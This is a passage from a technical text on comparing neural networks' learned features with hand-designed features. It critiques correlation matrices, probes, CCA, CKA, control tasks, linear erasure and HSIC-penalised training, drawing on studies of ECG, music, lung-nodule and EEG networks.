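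The most serious limitation of the matrix is that it correlates only one learned feature at a time with each hand-designed feature, while ordinary training allows a network to spread a property across many learned features. Suppose lesion brightness equals the sum of 16 learned features that are independent and vary equally. Each of them then correlates with brightness at $1/\sqrt{16}=0.25$, which is below every threshold in *RAD4XCNN*, although the 16 together determine brightness exactly. The vision transformer's lack of matches may have this cause, in which case it would not be evidence about local or global processing. A regression on many learned features at once would detect brightness in this example.

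## Comparing whole feature sets, with an untrained network as control

An encoder that spreads one property over 16 learned features hides it from a correlation matrix, and it can hide all its properties at once in the same way. Take two independent hand-designed features $h_1$ and $h_2$ with equal variance, and suppose that an encoder outputs

$$z_1 = \frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{h_1-h_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

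Each learned feature correlates with each hand-designed one at 0.71 in size, so neither has an obvious name. Yet $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ is exactly $h_1$.

Hadamard matrices extend this to larger sets. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two different rows, multiplied entry by entry, sum to zero. If the vector $h$ holds 64 independent hand-designed features of equal variance and $H$ is a 64 by 64 Hadamard matrix, let the encoder compute

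$$z = \tfrac{1}{8}Hh.$$

Every learned feature is now an equal mixture of all 64 hand-designed ones. Since $H^{\mathsf T}H$ is 64 times the identity matrix, $h=\frac18H^{\mathsf T}z$, and a linear regression on all 64 learned features recovers every hand-designed feature without error. Yet all 4,096 correlations are 0.125 in absolute value, far below 0.30, the lowest threshold that Prinzi and colleagues applied to breast ultrasound. An analyst who looked only at the correlation matrix would conclude that the two sets have almost nothing in common.

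### Regression in both directions

The analyst fits a weighted sum of the learned features to one hand-designed feature,

$$\hat h_k = b + \sum_j w_j z_j,$$

and then measures the fit on inputs that played no part in choosing the weights:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (h_{ik}-\hat h_{ik})^2}{\sum_i (h_{ik}-\bar h_k)^2}.$$

A model like this is called a probe. It must be tested on separate inputs, because a regression with $p$ unrelated predictors and $n$ cases has an expected $R^2$ of $p/(n-1)$ on its training data. With 640 learned features and 1,000 recordings, the expected $R^2$ would be 0.64 on the training data and below zero on new recordings if the embedding carried no information about the property.

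A high $R^2$ on new inputs means that a weighted sum of the learned features can extract the property. It does not show what any single feature represents, which matters a great deal when the decision module is a tree, because an ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold. In the Hadamard example, "$h_1$ is above 0" is a condition on the sum of 64 learned features. The tree cannot test this condition in one split, and the perfect probe does not help interpret the splits the tree does make. A low $R^2$ is also ambiguous, since the property may be present in a form that only a non-linear model can extract.

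The opposite regression predicts each learned feature, or the network's final output, from the hand-designed features. Its $R^2$ measures how much of the variance in that feature or output the hand-designed features explain. The two regressions can give very different results, so reporting only the probe can leave out learned features that the hand-designed ones don't explain. Suppose an embedding has 64 independent features of equal variance, one of which is loudness, and loudness is the only hand-designed feature. The probe for loudness has an $R^2$ of 1, but loudness explains only 1/64 of the variance in the embedding.

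Even a high value in this second direction does not show that the network computes its output from the named quantities, just as the enemy's paddle in Pong is not computed from the ball.

### Age and sex from electrocardiograms

In *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features*, Attia, Lerman and Friedman (2021) ran both regressions on two existing convolutional networks. One estimates a patient's age from an electrocardiogram (ECG), and the other classifies the patient's sex. Each takes ten seconds of signal from 12 leads, which record the heart's activity from different directions, and has 640 learned features at the end of its convolutional layers. The hand-designed features were 245 heights, areas, durations and intervals that clinical software extracted from each patient's median beat.

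The researchers drew 100,000 ECGs from the Mayo Clinic's archive for 1994 to 2017, separately from the recordings used to develop the two networks. They fitted their regressions on half of these ECGs and computed $R^2$ on the other half. In the first experiment, the regressions predicted the networks' outputs rather than the patients' true age and sex, because the researchers wanted to explain the networks.

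A linear model using the 245 features explained 57.1% of the variance in the age network's output and 49.4% in the sex network's. A small neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units raised this to 70.2% and 68.5%. (The paper's discussion swaps the last two figures.) About 30% of the variance in each output remains unexplained. Attia and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the networks use parts of the signal that nobody has named, the human definitions are imprecise, or the networks learned false associations from their training data. The paper's title suggests the first reason, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the three. Some of the remainder may also be variation between beats that cardiologists already know how to measure, since the networks received ten seconds of signal and the features describe mostly one median beat.

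In the other direction, linear probes reconstructed the human-selected features from the 640 learned ones. When the software measures a feature separately in each lead, the table gives the result for the best lead.

| Human-selected feature | $R^2$, age network | $R^2$, sex network |
|---|---|---|
| Average interval between beats | 0.835 | 0.818 |
| Maximum R amplitude (main upward spike) | 0.824 | 0.862 |
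| Maximum S amplitude (downward spike after it) | 0.805 | 0.855 |
| T-wave peak amplitude (recovery of the ventricles) | 0.774 | 0.794 |
| P-wave area (activation of the atria) | 0.725 | 0.676 |
| QRS duration (activation of the ventricles) | 0.670 | 0.753 |
| QT interval | 0.620 | 0.604 |
| PR interval | 0.429 | 0.368 |
| Q-wave duration | 0.411 | 0.379 |
| T-wave duration | 0.248 | 0.255 |

The probes predicted amplitudes and heart rate well but some durations poorly. Choosing the best lead inflates the results only a little. For the maximum R amplitude in the age network, averaging over all leads still gave an $R^2$ of 0.800.

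Attia and colleagues checked whether the probes succeeded only because the features correlate with age or sex, which the networks were trained to predict. The feature most closely related to the two targets was the maximum R amplitude, and its $R^2$ with age was only 0.13. Heart rate had practically no relation to age ($R^2$ of 0.0009), yet probes recovered it from the age network better than any other human-selected feature. They take this as support for the idea that some learned features "are natural in ECGs" and do not depend on the task.

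That may be right, but heart rate could also be readable simply because the convolutional layers preserve it, whatever their weights. This could also explain why the results follow a similar order in the two columns, since the two networks share an architecture. A network with random weights would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study did not include one. The authors also write that the networks "predominantly use" human-recognisable features, but neither regression measures which features the networks use to make their decisions.

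### Canonical correlation analysis

Regression treats one side as the target. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats both sides alike. Let $X$ be the table of learned features, with one row per input and $p$ columns, and $Y$ the table of hand-designed features with $q$ columns, all centred to a mean of zero. CCA looks for one weighted sum of each that correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\ Yb).$$

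It then finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the smaller set is used up. In practice, a program replaces the columns of each table with an orthonormal basis, $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$, and the canonical correlations are the singular values of $Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_Y$. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), researchers usually average either the correlations or their squares to get one score. In the Hadamard example, all 64 canonical correlations are 1.

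Attia and colleagues found 13 canonical correlations of at least 0.85 for the age network and 15 for the sex network, out of 245. These correlations are too high to be due to chance, since random-matrix theory puts the largest canonical correlation between two unrelated sets of 640 and 245 features at about 0.18 for 50,000 recordings. They point out that these counts are not small, because the human-selected features are highly redundant and 14 principal components, their main directions of variation, contain 90% of their variance.

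The comparison suggests, but doesn't show, that the networks share nearly everything in the human-selected set. CCA doesn't account for how much variance a weighted sum carries, so the 13 shared directions may not be the ones that contain the 90% of variance. Regressing the 14 principal components on the embedding would have shown how much of that variance the networks share.

CCA ignores how much variance a direction has because its result stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of either set, including one that stretches a direction a thousandfold. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) presents this as an advantage, since a network's representation typically goes through a linear transformation and a shift before later use, so the next layer could undo the stretch. An ordinary decision tree doesn't transform its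 inputs this way. Rescaling a single feature doesn't affect it, but mixing features does, so two embeddings that CCA treats as identical can require very different trees.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object to the invariance itself. They prove that a measure with this property gives the same score to every embedding whose features span as many independent directions as there are inputs, because that many features can fit any set of values exactly, including random ones. Chance correlations become high well before that limit. With 1,000 recordings instead of 50,000, the largest chance correlation between feature sets the size of Attia and colleagues' would be about 0.99.

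A common remedy, SVCCA, reduces each feature set to the principal components that explain most of its variance (e.g. 99%) and then applies CCA to them. This removes the low-variance directions, but CCA still gives all the remaining ones equal weight.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues propose centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. In its linear form it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F},$$

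where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. The numerator adds up the squared covariances of every learned feature with every hand-designed one, apart from a constant factor, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. If each set contains just one feature, CKA is the squared Pearson correlation. An equivalent calculation first measures how similar each pair of inputs is within $X$ and within $Y$, and then compares the two tables of similarities.

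Rotating either feature set or multiplying all its values by one constant leaves CKA unchanged. The scaled Hadamard matrix is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so CKA is exactly 1 in that example. Other linear transformations change CKA because it weights each direction in proportion to its variance.

To test similarity measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks of the same design from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. They identified the correct layer in 99.3% of cases with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, at most 15.1% with SVCCA and at most 10.6% with CCA. Guessing would be right roughly 10% of the time. But on transformers, all the measures did reasonably well and one version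 of CCA was among the best, so the ranking depends on the type of network.

This test concerns two networks that ought to be alike. Hand-designed features raise other difficulties, and four of them are easy to demonstrate.

- *One large direction can dominate.* Let each set have 100 independent directions, of which they share only one. If that direction has a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 1, CKA is 0.99, while the mean canonical correlation is 0.01. Hand-designed features have units, so an area in square millimetres can drown out a dozen ratios unless the analyst standardises the columns first.
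- *A single input can dominate.* For two sets of ten unrelated features and 1,000 inputs, CKA is about 0.01. If one corrupted recording lies 100 standard deviations from the mean in both sets, CKA rises to about 0.77.
- *Small samples inflate it.* For unrelated random features, CKA is roughly $\sqrt{pq/((n+p)(n+q))}$. With 1,000 features on each side this is 0.02 for 50,000 inputs but 0.87 for 150. Published criticism addresses this bias: *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) deals with it in comparisons between brains and networks. Kornblith and colleagues themselves mention that an unbiased estimator exists for the quantity in the numerator.
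- *A low value does not mean that a property is missing.* If an embedding of $p$ independent features with equal variance contains all $q$ hand-designed ones exactly, CKA is only $\sqrt{q/p}$. One perfectly readable feature among 100 gives 0.1.

The small-sample and low-value problems both apply to *On The Potential of The Fractal Geometry and The CNNs' Ability* (El Zini, Musharrafieh and Awad, 2024). The study compared the layers of four well-known image networks with several hand-designed features on 150 photographs of steel surfaces. One set of features consisted of fractal dimensions, which describe how the detail in a shape changes with the scale of measurement. No layer had a CKA or CCA score above 0.1 with the fractal features, while some layers scored up to 1.00 with edge detectors. The paper concludes that the networks cannot encode fractal features.

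That conclusion is much too strong, because CKA can be 0.1 for a feature that a probe would recover perfectly. A fractal dimension also involves logarithms of counts, which a linear measure may miss. The CCA scores of 0.04 to 0.08 must come from some further step that the method section does not describe, because with only 150 images, plain CCA should return 1 for almost any wide layer and any feature. The networks' predictions are better evidence that the fractal features are different. A small network trained on those features agreed with the image networks on no more than half of the test images, while the image networks agreed with one another on almost all of them.

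### Learned and hand-designed features of orchestral music

Yanchenko, Soltani and colleagues (2021), in *A Methodology for Exploring Deep Convolutional Features in Relation to Hand-Crafted Features*, combined CKA with the control that the ECG study lacked. They used three collections of four-second recordings:

- NSynth: 50,000 single notes, to be sorted into eight instrument families.
- Composer: 19,667 excerpts from works by five composers, all played by the Berlin Philharmonic under Karajan.
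- Beethoven: 52,999 excerpts from the nine symphonies in recordings by ten orchestras, where the task is to identify the orchestra.

The input in each case was a mel-spectrogram, a grid of sound levels in 128 frequency bands over time. The networks had three convolutional layers with 10, 20 and 30 channels. The researchers tried five kinds of convolution and trained each network from five random starts. The "regular" kind uses an ordinary sliding filter. In the "deformable" kind, the last layer's filter can shift the positions it reads.

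The researchers computed the hand-designed features from the same spectrograms, separately for each frequency band. The features were the mean power, the time until the band fades to −70 decibels, the mean response to a wavelet (a short wave-shaped filter), and a set of other statistics of that response. To compare the sets fairly, they trained the same simple classifier, a logistic regression, on each set and on the output of the last convolutional layer.

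| Input to the classifier | NSynth, % | Composer, % | Beethoven, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 26.5 | 25.2 | 10.4 |
| Mean power | 66.8 | 27.5 | 12.9 |
| Time to −70 dB | 57.0 | 35.0 | 23.9 |
| Mean wavelet response | 60.7 | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Other wavelet statistics | 74.4 | 59.6 | 66.3 |
| All four hand-designed sets | 84.1 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| Learned features, regular | 96.4 | 72.4 | 82.3 |
| Learned features, deformable | 97.8 | 75.8 | 84.1 |

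The learned features are clearly better, although the hand-designed ones come close to the weaker networks, which are not in the table. Yanchenko and colleagues also trained a plain network with one hidden layer directly on the spectrogram, and they write that both kinds of feature outperform it. Their results contradict this for the hand-designed features, because the plain network reached 96.9%, 64.9% and 76.3% on the three tasks, higher than every hand-designed set, though only barely on Composer.

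The training and test sets have almost the same class proportions, which suggests that the researchers assigned excerpts to the sets individually. If so, excerpts from the same performance appear in both sets, and a classifier could recognise an orchestra partly by the sound of the hall or the age of the microphones.

CKA was high in the early layers for NSynth and in the middle layers for Composer. In the last layer, the mean wavelet response was relatively similar to the learned features in all three collections. Sampling bias is not a concern for the regular network, because its last layer has at most 720 features and there were tens of thousands of excerpts. The researchers also plotted random noise as a baseline. For the first convolution and its pooling step, however, they averaged the channels to save computing time, so the values for these layers describe an average channel, which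 may look more like a blurred spectrogram than any single channel does.

They then checked the CKA results by joining the two kinds of feature. The logic is that a hand-designed feature which resembles the learned ones should add little to the accuracy. On the Beethoven task, with the regular network, they obtained:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, % (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Learned features alone | 82.32 (0.40) |
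| With mean power | 82.35 (0.34) |
| With time to −70 dB | 82.60 (0.45) |
| With other wavelet statistics | 83.44 (0.42) |
| With mean wavelet response | 83.58 (0.50) |
| With all four | 84.23 (0.31) |

Combining all four feature sets added almost two percentage points, so the last layer had lost some useful information from the spectrogram or made it harder to use. The gain was similar on Composer, from 72.41% to 74.71%, and there was little room for improvement on NSynth.

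The mean wavelet response improved the accuracy more than any other single set, while mean power did not improve it. Yanchenko and colleagues say that neither improved it, and that this confirms the similarities because these two sets were the most similar to the learned features. The result for mean power does not confirm its similarity, because mean power alone identifies the orchestra barely better than guessing. A feature with no information about the orchestra cannot improve the accuracy, whether or not it resembles the learned ones.

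A second set of tasks also points to lost information. The regular network had learned to distinguish orchestras, and a classifier on its last layer identified which symphony was playing in 47.4% of excerpts. A classifier using the four hand-designed feature sets reached 53.6%, and a network trained directly on this task reached 62.0%. The researchers describe learned features as robust across tasks, but that description fits their NSynth results better than this result.

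### What the untrained networks do to a claim of discovery

Yanchenko and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights. Classification from every layer of these networks was well above chance, and training improved it only for the later layers. More surprisingly, the last layer, as measured by CKA, was more similar to the hand-designed features before training than after it in all three collections. The early layers were highly similar to those features both before and after training.

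The untrained networks had learned nothing, so their similarity to the hand-designed features must come from the architecture and from the input, which both kinds of feature share. A random filter slid over a spectrogram computes local weighted sums, pooling condenses them, and the hand-designed features are also summaries of local weighted sums. Training then moved the last layer away from these summaries and towards something that separated the classes better. Without the untrained networks for comparison, it would have been natural to conclude that the trained networks had learned classical signal processing on their own. Parts of the paper still suggest that convolutions may work so well for audio because they "recover" such features.

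A claim that training produced a feature is therefore a claim about a difference,

$$\Delta = s(\text{trained network}) - s(\text{untrained network}),$$

where $s$ can be an $R^2$, a CKA value or a correlation. For the measurement to be fair, the untrained network needs the same architecture, preprocessing and inputs, and the analyst should average over several sets of random weights, because a single set may be unusual. In the music study, $\Delta$ was negative for the last layer. In the heartbeat study by Ferretti and colleagues and in the ECG study, nobody knows it. The 0.835 for heart rate might fall to 0.2 in an untrained network or stay where it is, and the claim that the network learned to measure heart rate depends on which of these happens.

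If a probe can read heart rate from the trained encoder's output, the output contains that information, even if a probe can also read it from an untrained network's output. This may be all that matters to someone who wants to know what information reaches a decision tree, for instance whether a supposedly anonymous embedding reveals a patient's sex.

$\Delta$ can also be near zero when training has changed the network. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different photograph collections had similar early layers, and that both were much less similar to untrained networks. So training can make networks more alike without making them resemble anything a person has designed. It can also change how a network encodes a property without changing how well a probe decodes it, which is hard to notice from accuracy alone.

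### Control tasks for probes

Research on language models has a second control that addresses this problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read the part of speech of each word from ELMo, a language model that represents a word by a list of numbers depending on its sentence. A probe could do well here by recognising the word and memorising its usual tag. To find out how much a probe can memorise, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept it fixed wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe on these meaningless tags. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

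$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so it was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but far more able to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual method of restraining such probes, did not help.

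They also made an untrained control, by keeping ELMo's trained word vectors and replacing the layers that bring in the context with random ones. The results for linear probes were:

| Representation | Real task, % | Control task, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random context layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

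The second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than random layers, but training still seems to have added information about parts of speech. In the control task, individual words are harder to recognise from the second layer, so a probe that still reaches 96.6% is probably relying on something more general.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. That is reasonable, but high selectivity doesn't show that the encoding came from training, because the random layers also had a selectivity of 20.6. A study of an encoder needs both the selectivity control and the untrained network, because they answer different questions.

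*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task, since the representation may make the words easy to identify. It reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, although the paper's other tests indicated that the method itself learned little. Hewitt and Liang's figures support the objection. The same kind of linear probe scored between 65.2% and 75.7% on random tags across different layers, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

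Applying the idea to images and signals takes some thought. Words recur, and a probe can memorise them, but no two ultrasound images are the same. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts the control to numerical targets by shuffling them at random among the inputs, and reports

$$1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the shuffled task}}.$$

The best prediction of a shuffled target on new inputs is its mean. With squared error, the measure is therefore close to the ordinary $R^2$ and adds little to it.

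A control for an encoder should instead assign random values to whatever does recur in the data, such as patients, machines or performances. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example from language models. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state of the model will succeed, and success is more common for states from early in the model's written reasoning. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising the position. One control gives each position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers had a higher area under the ROC curve than the second control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

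For heartbeats, the equivalent would be to give every patient a random number and train a probe to predict it from the embedding. If a probe trained on a random split of segments, like the one Ferretti and colleagues used, predicts the random numbers with an $R^2$ of 0.6, it can recognise patients, and an $R^2$ of 0.6 for amplitude would be no evidence that the embedding follows amplitude from beat to beat. Shuffling the real amplitudes among each patient's segments would show how well a probe can do from patients' typical values alone. Splitting the data by patient prevents the probe from relying on memorised patients, and it takes no extra work when the patients are labelled.

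## Testing whether the decision depends on a feature

An embedding can contain a property that the decision module never uses. Suppose an encoder outputs two learned features, a lesion's size $z_1$ and its brightness $z_2$, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The decision module is a tree with one condition, which classifies a lesion as malignant if $z_1 > 1$. A probe would recover brightness perfectly, and the tree would classify bright lesions as malignant far more often than dark ones. But changing $z_2$ while holding $z_1$ fixed would never change the tree's decision.

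We can see this from the tree, because $z_2$ does not appear in it. But the tree does not show whether the diagnosis depends on the brightness of the image. If the encoder computes $z_1$ by counting the pixels above a certain grey level, a brighter image of the same lesion will have a larger $z_1$, and the diagnosis may change. To test for this dependence, we have to intervene on the input, the embedding, a single learned feature or the training itself.

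### Changing one property of the input

The most direct test is to make a copy $x'$ of an input $x$ that differs from it in one property, and run both through the pipeline. With $f$ as the encoder and $g$ as the decision module, the effect is

$$\Delta = g(f(x')) - g(f(x)),$$

or, if the output is a class, the share of inputs whose class changes. The encoder and the tree stay exactly as they are, so the result applies to the pipeline in use. The altered Pong games, with an invisible or a frozen enemy paddle, were tests of this kind.

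Changing only the property being tested is hard. For example, playing an electrocardiogram 10% faster raises the heart rate from 60 to 66 beats per minute, but it also shortens a QRS complex of 100 milliseconds to 91. Cutting 100 milliseconds from each flat stretch between beats instead raises the rate to 67 without changing the waves. But each cut may leave a small step in the signal, and a filter that detects steps will respond to it. As a control, the analyst can replace the same 100-millisecond pieces with pieces of equal length from elsewhere in the recording, which leaves joints in the signal but doesn't change the rate. If the decisions change just as often, the joints are causing the changes.

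An edit that changes only one property can also produce an unrealistic signal. In a real heart the QT interval shortens as the rate rises, so a fast rhythm with an unchanged QT interval is rare in the training data, and the encoder's response to it may reveal little about how it handles ordinary patients. The analyst also has to vary the property over its whole range, because a tree splits on thresholds and a small change can have no effect even when the decision depends on the property. For example, raising the rate from 60 to 67 will not cross a threshold at 100.

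### Erasing a property from the embedding

When no one knows how to edit the input, the analyst can remove the property from the embedding. Let $c$ be the list of covariances between each learned feature and the property $h$. Linear erasure subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along $c$:

$$z' = z - \frac{c\,c^{\mathsf T}(z-\bar z)}{c^{\mathsf T}c}.$$

Every coordinate of $z'$ then has zero covariance with $h$, so a linear probe for $h$ can do no better than predict its mean. The analyst runs the decision module on $z'$ and counts the decisions that change. Since almost any damage to an embedding changes some decisions, the analyst should compare this count with the count after erasing a random direction that carries the same variance.

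The erasure tests the existing decision tree only if the analyst does not refit it afterward, although the tree's thresholds then apply to features that the subtraction has mixed together. Refitting changes the test to whether the remaining information is enough for the task, and the new tree may succeed using different rules from the old one.

Erasure also removes more than its target. In the lesion example, erasing size leaves a single combination, $z_2 - 0.9z_1$, from which a linear probe can recover only 19% of the variance in brightness. If the decisions then get worse, the loss of information about brightness could be the reason.

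It can also remove too little. Let $h$ be +1 for large lesions and −1 for small ones, let $s$ be a sign chosen at random for each image, and let the embedding be

$$z = (s,\ s\,h).$$

Neither feature correlates with size, so $c$ is zero and there is nothing to erase. But the product of the two features is exactly $h$, and a tree with three conditions can recover it by first testing whether $s$ is positive and then testing the sign of the second feature on each branch. A linear formula refitted after the erasure cannot use this information, but a tree can use all of it. Before concluding that a tree does not depend on a property, the analyst should therefore try to predict the property from $z'$ with a non-linear probe, preferably a tree of the same depth.

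### Replacing a learned feature

An analyst can test an interpretation of a learned feature by replacing the feature with the quantity it is thought to measure. Suppose a tree contains the condition $z_3 > 0.8$ and the analyst believes $z_3$ measures lesion area. The two have different units, so the analyst first fits a curve that predicts $z_3$ from area on one set of images. On another set, the analyst replaces $z_3$ with the fitted value and changes nothing else. If the tree's decisions hardly change, area contains the information the tree uses from $z_3$.

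That conclusion requires a baseline, in which the analyst replaces $z_3$ with its mean or shuffles its values among the images. If the decisions stay the same there too, the tree barely depends on $z_3$, and the successful substitution isn't evidence of what $z_3$ means. Even with a good baseline, the test can't distinguish area from another quantity that correlates strongly with it in the test images.

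Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Features Using Radiologist-Defined Semantic Features and Traditional Quantitative Features*, ran substitutions in the opposite direction, starting with readable features of lung nodules and replacing them with learned ones. They used CT scans of 185 patients from a screening trial, 58 of whom developed cancer. A radiologist had scored 20 properties of each nodule, such as diameter, texture and whether it contained air (cavitation). A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached its best accuracy of 83.78% with 13 of these properties.

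For each of the 13, Paul and colleagues found the five learned features that correlated with it most strongly. They replaced the radiologist's feature with the best match, then the best two, and so on up to five, and checked whether the accuracy returned to 83.78%. It did for eight of the 13 with features from Vgg-S, a network trained on everyday photographs, and for four with features from their own network, trained on lung nodules. After a similar experiment with computed features such as volume and roundness, they considered 26 features of Vgg-S and 12 of their own network "explained".

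The correlations behind these substitutions are weak. Two Vgg-S features with correlations of 0.39 and 0.36 replaced cavitation, and in the other network a single feature with a correlation of 0.27 did. With 185 patients and 560 usable features, the best match for an unrelated property would typically reach about 0.23. The Vgg-S feature with the 0.39 correlation, number 3353, also helped to replace the nodule's long diameter, so this method interprets the same learned feature as both the presence of air and the nodule's length.

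Equal accuracy does not establish that the substitute does the same job, because two classifiers can each be right about 155 patients (83.78%) and still disagree about 60 of the 185. The other 12 features also remain in place, and if they can make up for the loss of cavitation, almost any substitute will pass. Paul and colleagues measured the accuracy after removing each feature without replacing it, and a substitute has to beat that figure. They also chose the 13 features by their accuracy on the same 185 patients, which makes the 83.78% target somewhat optimistic.

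### Training a network that cannot use a known feature

All these tests use networks that have already been trained. *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals* (Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues, 2020), a study led from the Technion in Israel, intervened during training. It penalized networks for carrying information about chosen hand-designed features, then examined what the networks could still do.

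The penalty is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a batch of $n$ recordings, with $h_i$ the hand-designed and $z_i$ the learned features of recording $i$, the program computes two tables of similarities,

$$K_{ij} = e^{-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/\sigma^2}, \qquad L_{ij} = e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/\tau^2},$$

and compares them:

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KCLC).$$

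The matrix $C$ subtracts the means, and the widths $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are set from the typical distances between recordings. HSIC is large when recordings with similar hand-designed features also have similar learned features. With linear similarities, HSIC equals the numerator of CKA up to a constant factor. The non-linear similarities used here also pick up non-linear dependence, and with unlimited data HSIC is zero only if the two sets of features are independent. HSIC would detect lesion size in the random-sign example, where linear erasure finds nothing.

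Training minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times HSIC. The network has 12 convolutional layers and 512 learned features. Its last layer also receives the forbidden hand-designed features, so the network gains little by rebuilding them. Beer and colleagues could not get both acceptable accuracy and sufficient independence without this extra input.

Beer and colleagues' first task was to detect atrial fibrillation in 8,482 short electrocardiograms, 771 of which showed it. In this condition the atria fire chaotically, so the P wave disappears and the intervals between R peaks become irregular. One set of hand-designed features was eight statistics of these intervals, and the other was seven measurements from the window just before each R peak, where the P wave normally appears. They balanced the two classes, so guessing would be right half the time.

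They then removed the hand-designed features and tested whether, from the learned features alone, one small non-linear network could predict the removed features and another could predict the diagnosis. The last column of the table is not in the paper and follows from an argument below.

| Removed features | Diagnosis from the removed features alone, % | Mean $R^2$ for predicting the removed features | Diagnosis from the learned features alone, % | Ceiling under full independence, % |
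|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.51 (intervals), 0.10 (P wave) | 94 | – |
| Intervals | 93.9 | 0.018 | 57 | 56.1 |
| P wave | 87.3 | −0.082 | 58 | 62.7 |
| Both | 95.5 | −0.007 | 52 | 54.5 |

The removal worked, since the probes could no longer predict the removed features. With both sets removed, the accuracy of the learned features did not differ significantly from chance. Beer and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the features that cardiologists already use and little else.

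The collapse cannot carry that conclusion, because it would have happened anyway. Suppose the removed features give the right diagnosis with probability $a$, and call both diagnoses equally often. A diagnosis from independent learned features then agrees with theirs exactly half the time. Whenever it is right, either it agrees with theirs or theirs is wrong, so its accuracy is at most

$$0.5 + (1-a) = 1.5 - a.$$

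This is 54.5% for both sets together. Even if the network had learned a perfect new sign of atrial fibrillation, that sign would be strongly associated with irregular intervals, because atrial fibrillation causes both, and the penalty would have stopped the network from using it. Beer and colleagues attribute the sharp fall after removing one set to the strong correlation between the two.

The complete networks provide better evidence because their last layer also received the hand-designed features, so they have no such ceiling. With both sets, the complete network reached 92.1%, below the 95.5% that a simple network reached with the hand-designed features alone. With the interval features, it reached 94.5%, against 93.9% for the simple network. The learned features therefore added little or nothing, as Beer and colleagues claim, although scoring below the simple network in the first comparison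 suggests that the training was not ideal.

A curve averaged over 3,839 heartbeats shows how much each moment of the signal contributes to the networks' score for atrial fibrillation. The curve peaked near the start of the P-wave window when the network could not use the interval features, and closer to the R peak when it could not use the P-wave features. The claim that the network relies on P waves when it cannot use the intervals is based on this shift. The shift is highly statistically significant, but the learned features behind the first curve were right only 57% of the time, so that curve shows what a very weak detector responds to.

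The second task was to tell REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements, from other sleep, using 187,358 half-minute pieces of electroencephalogram (EEG). The forbidden features were the shares of signal power in four frequency bands. Removing them had almost no cost:

| | Without removal | Frequency features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean $R^2$ for predicting the frequency features | 0.72 | −0.037 |
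| Accuracy of the learned features alone, % | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| Accuracy of the complete network, % | 90.9 | 90.2 |

About 80% of the pieces are non-REM sleep, so always answering "non-REM" would score about 80%. The frequency features are also much weaker predictors than the heartbeat features, scoring 69.5% in a balanced test, so making decisions fully independent of them lowers the achievable accuracy less. If the frequency features err equally often in both classes, fully independent decisions can be at most about 90% accurate, which is about what the network scored.

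The frequency bands were thus easy to read from the original network but unnecessary for the task. The original network may still have used them. Its activation clearly peaked at slow waves, a low-frequency pattern, and in the retrained network that peak was lost in noise. Training under a penalty produces a different network, so its success shows only that the task has another solution.

Beer and colleagues used the retrained network to test whether eye movements leave a usable trace in the EEG. They used separate electrodes, whose signal the network never received, to locate 5,556 eye movements. Around these movements, the original network's activation was noisy, but the retrained network's had a distinct peak. The peak disappeared when they shifted the marked times by increasingly large random amounts, as expected if the network responds to the eye movements themselves.

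### Comparing decisions pair by pair

Paul and colleagues' substitutes were as accurate as the originals, but they may not have done the same job. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) measured this kind of equivalence directly and used the measure to search for formulas that could replace a whole convolutional network.

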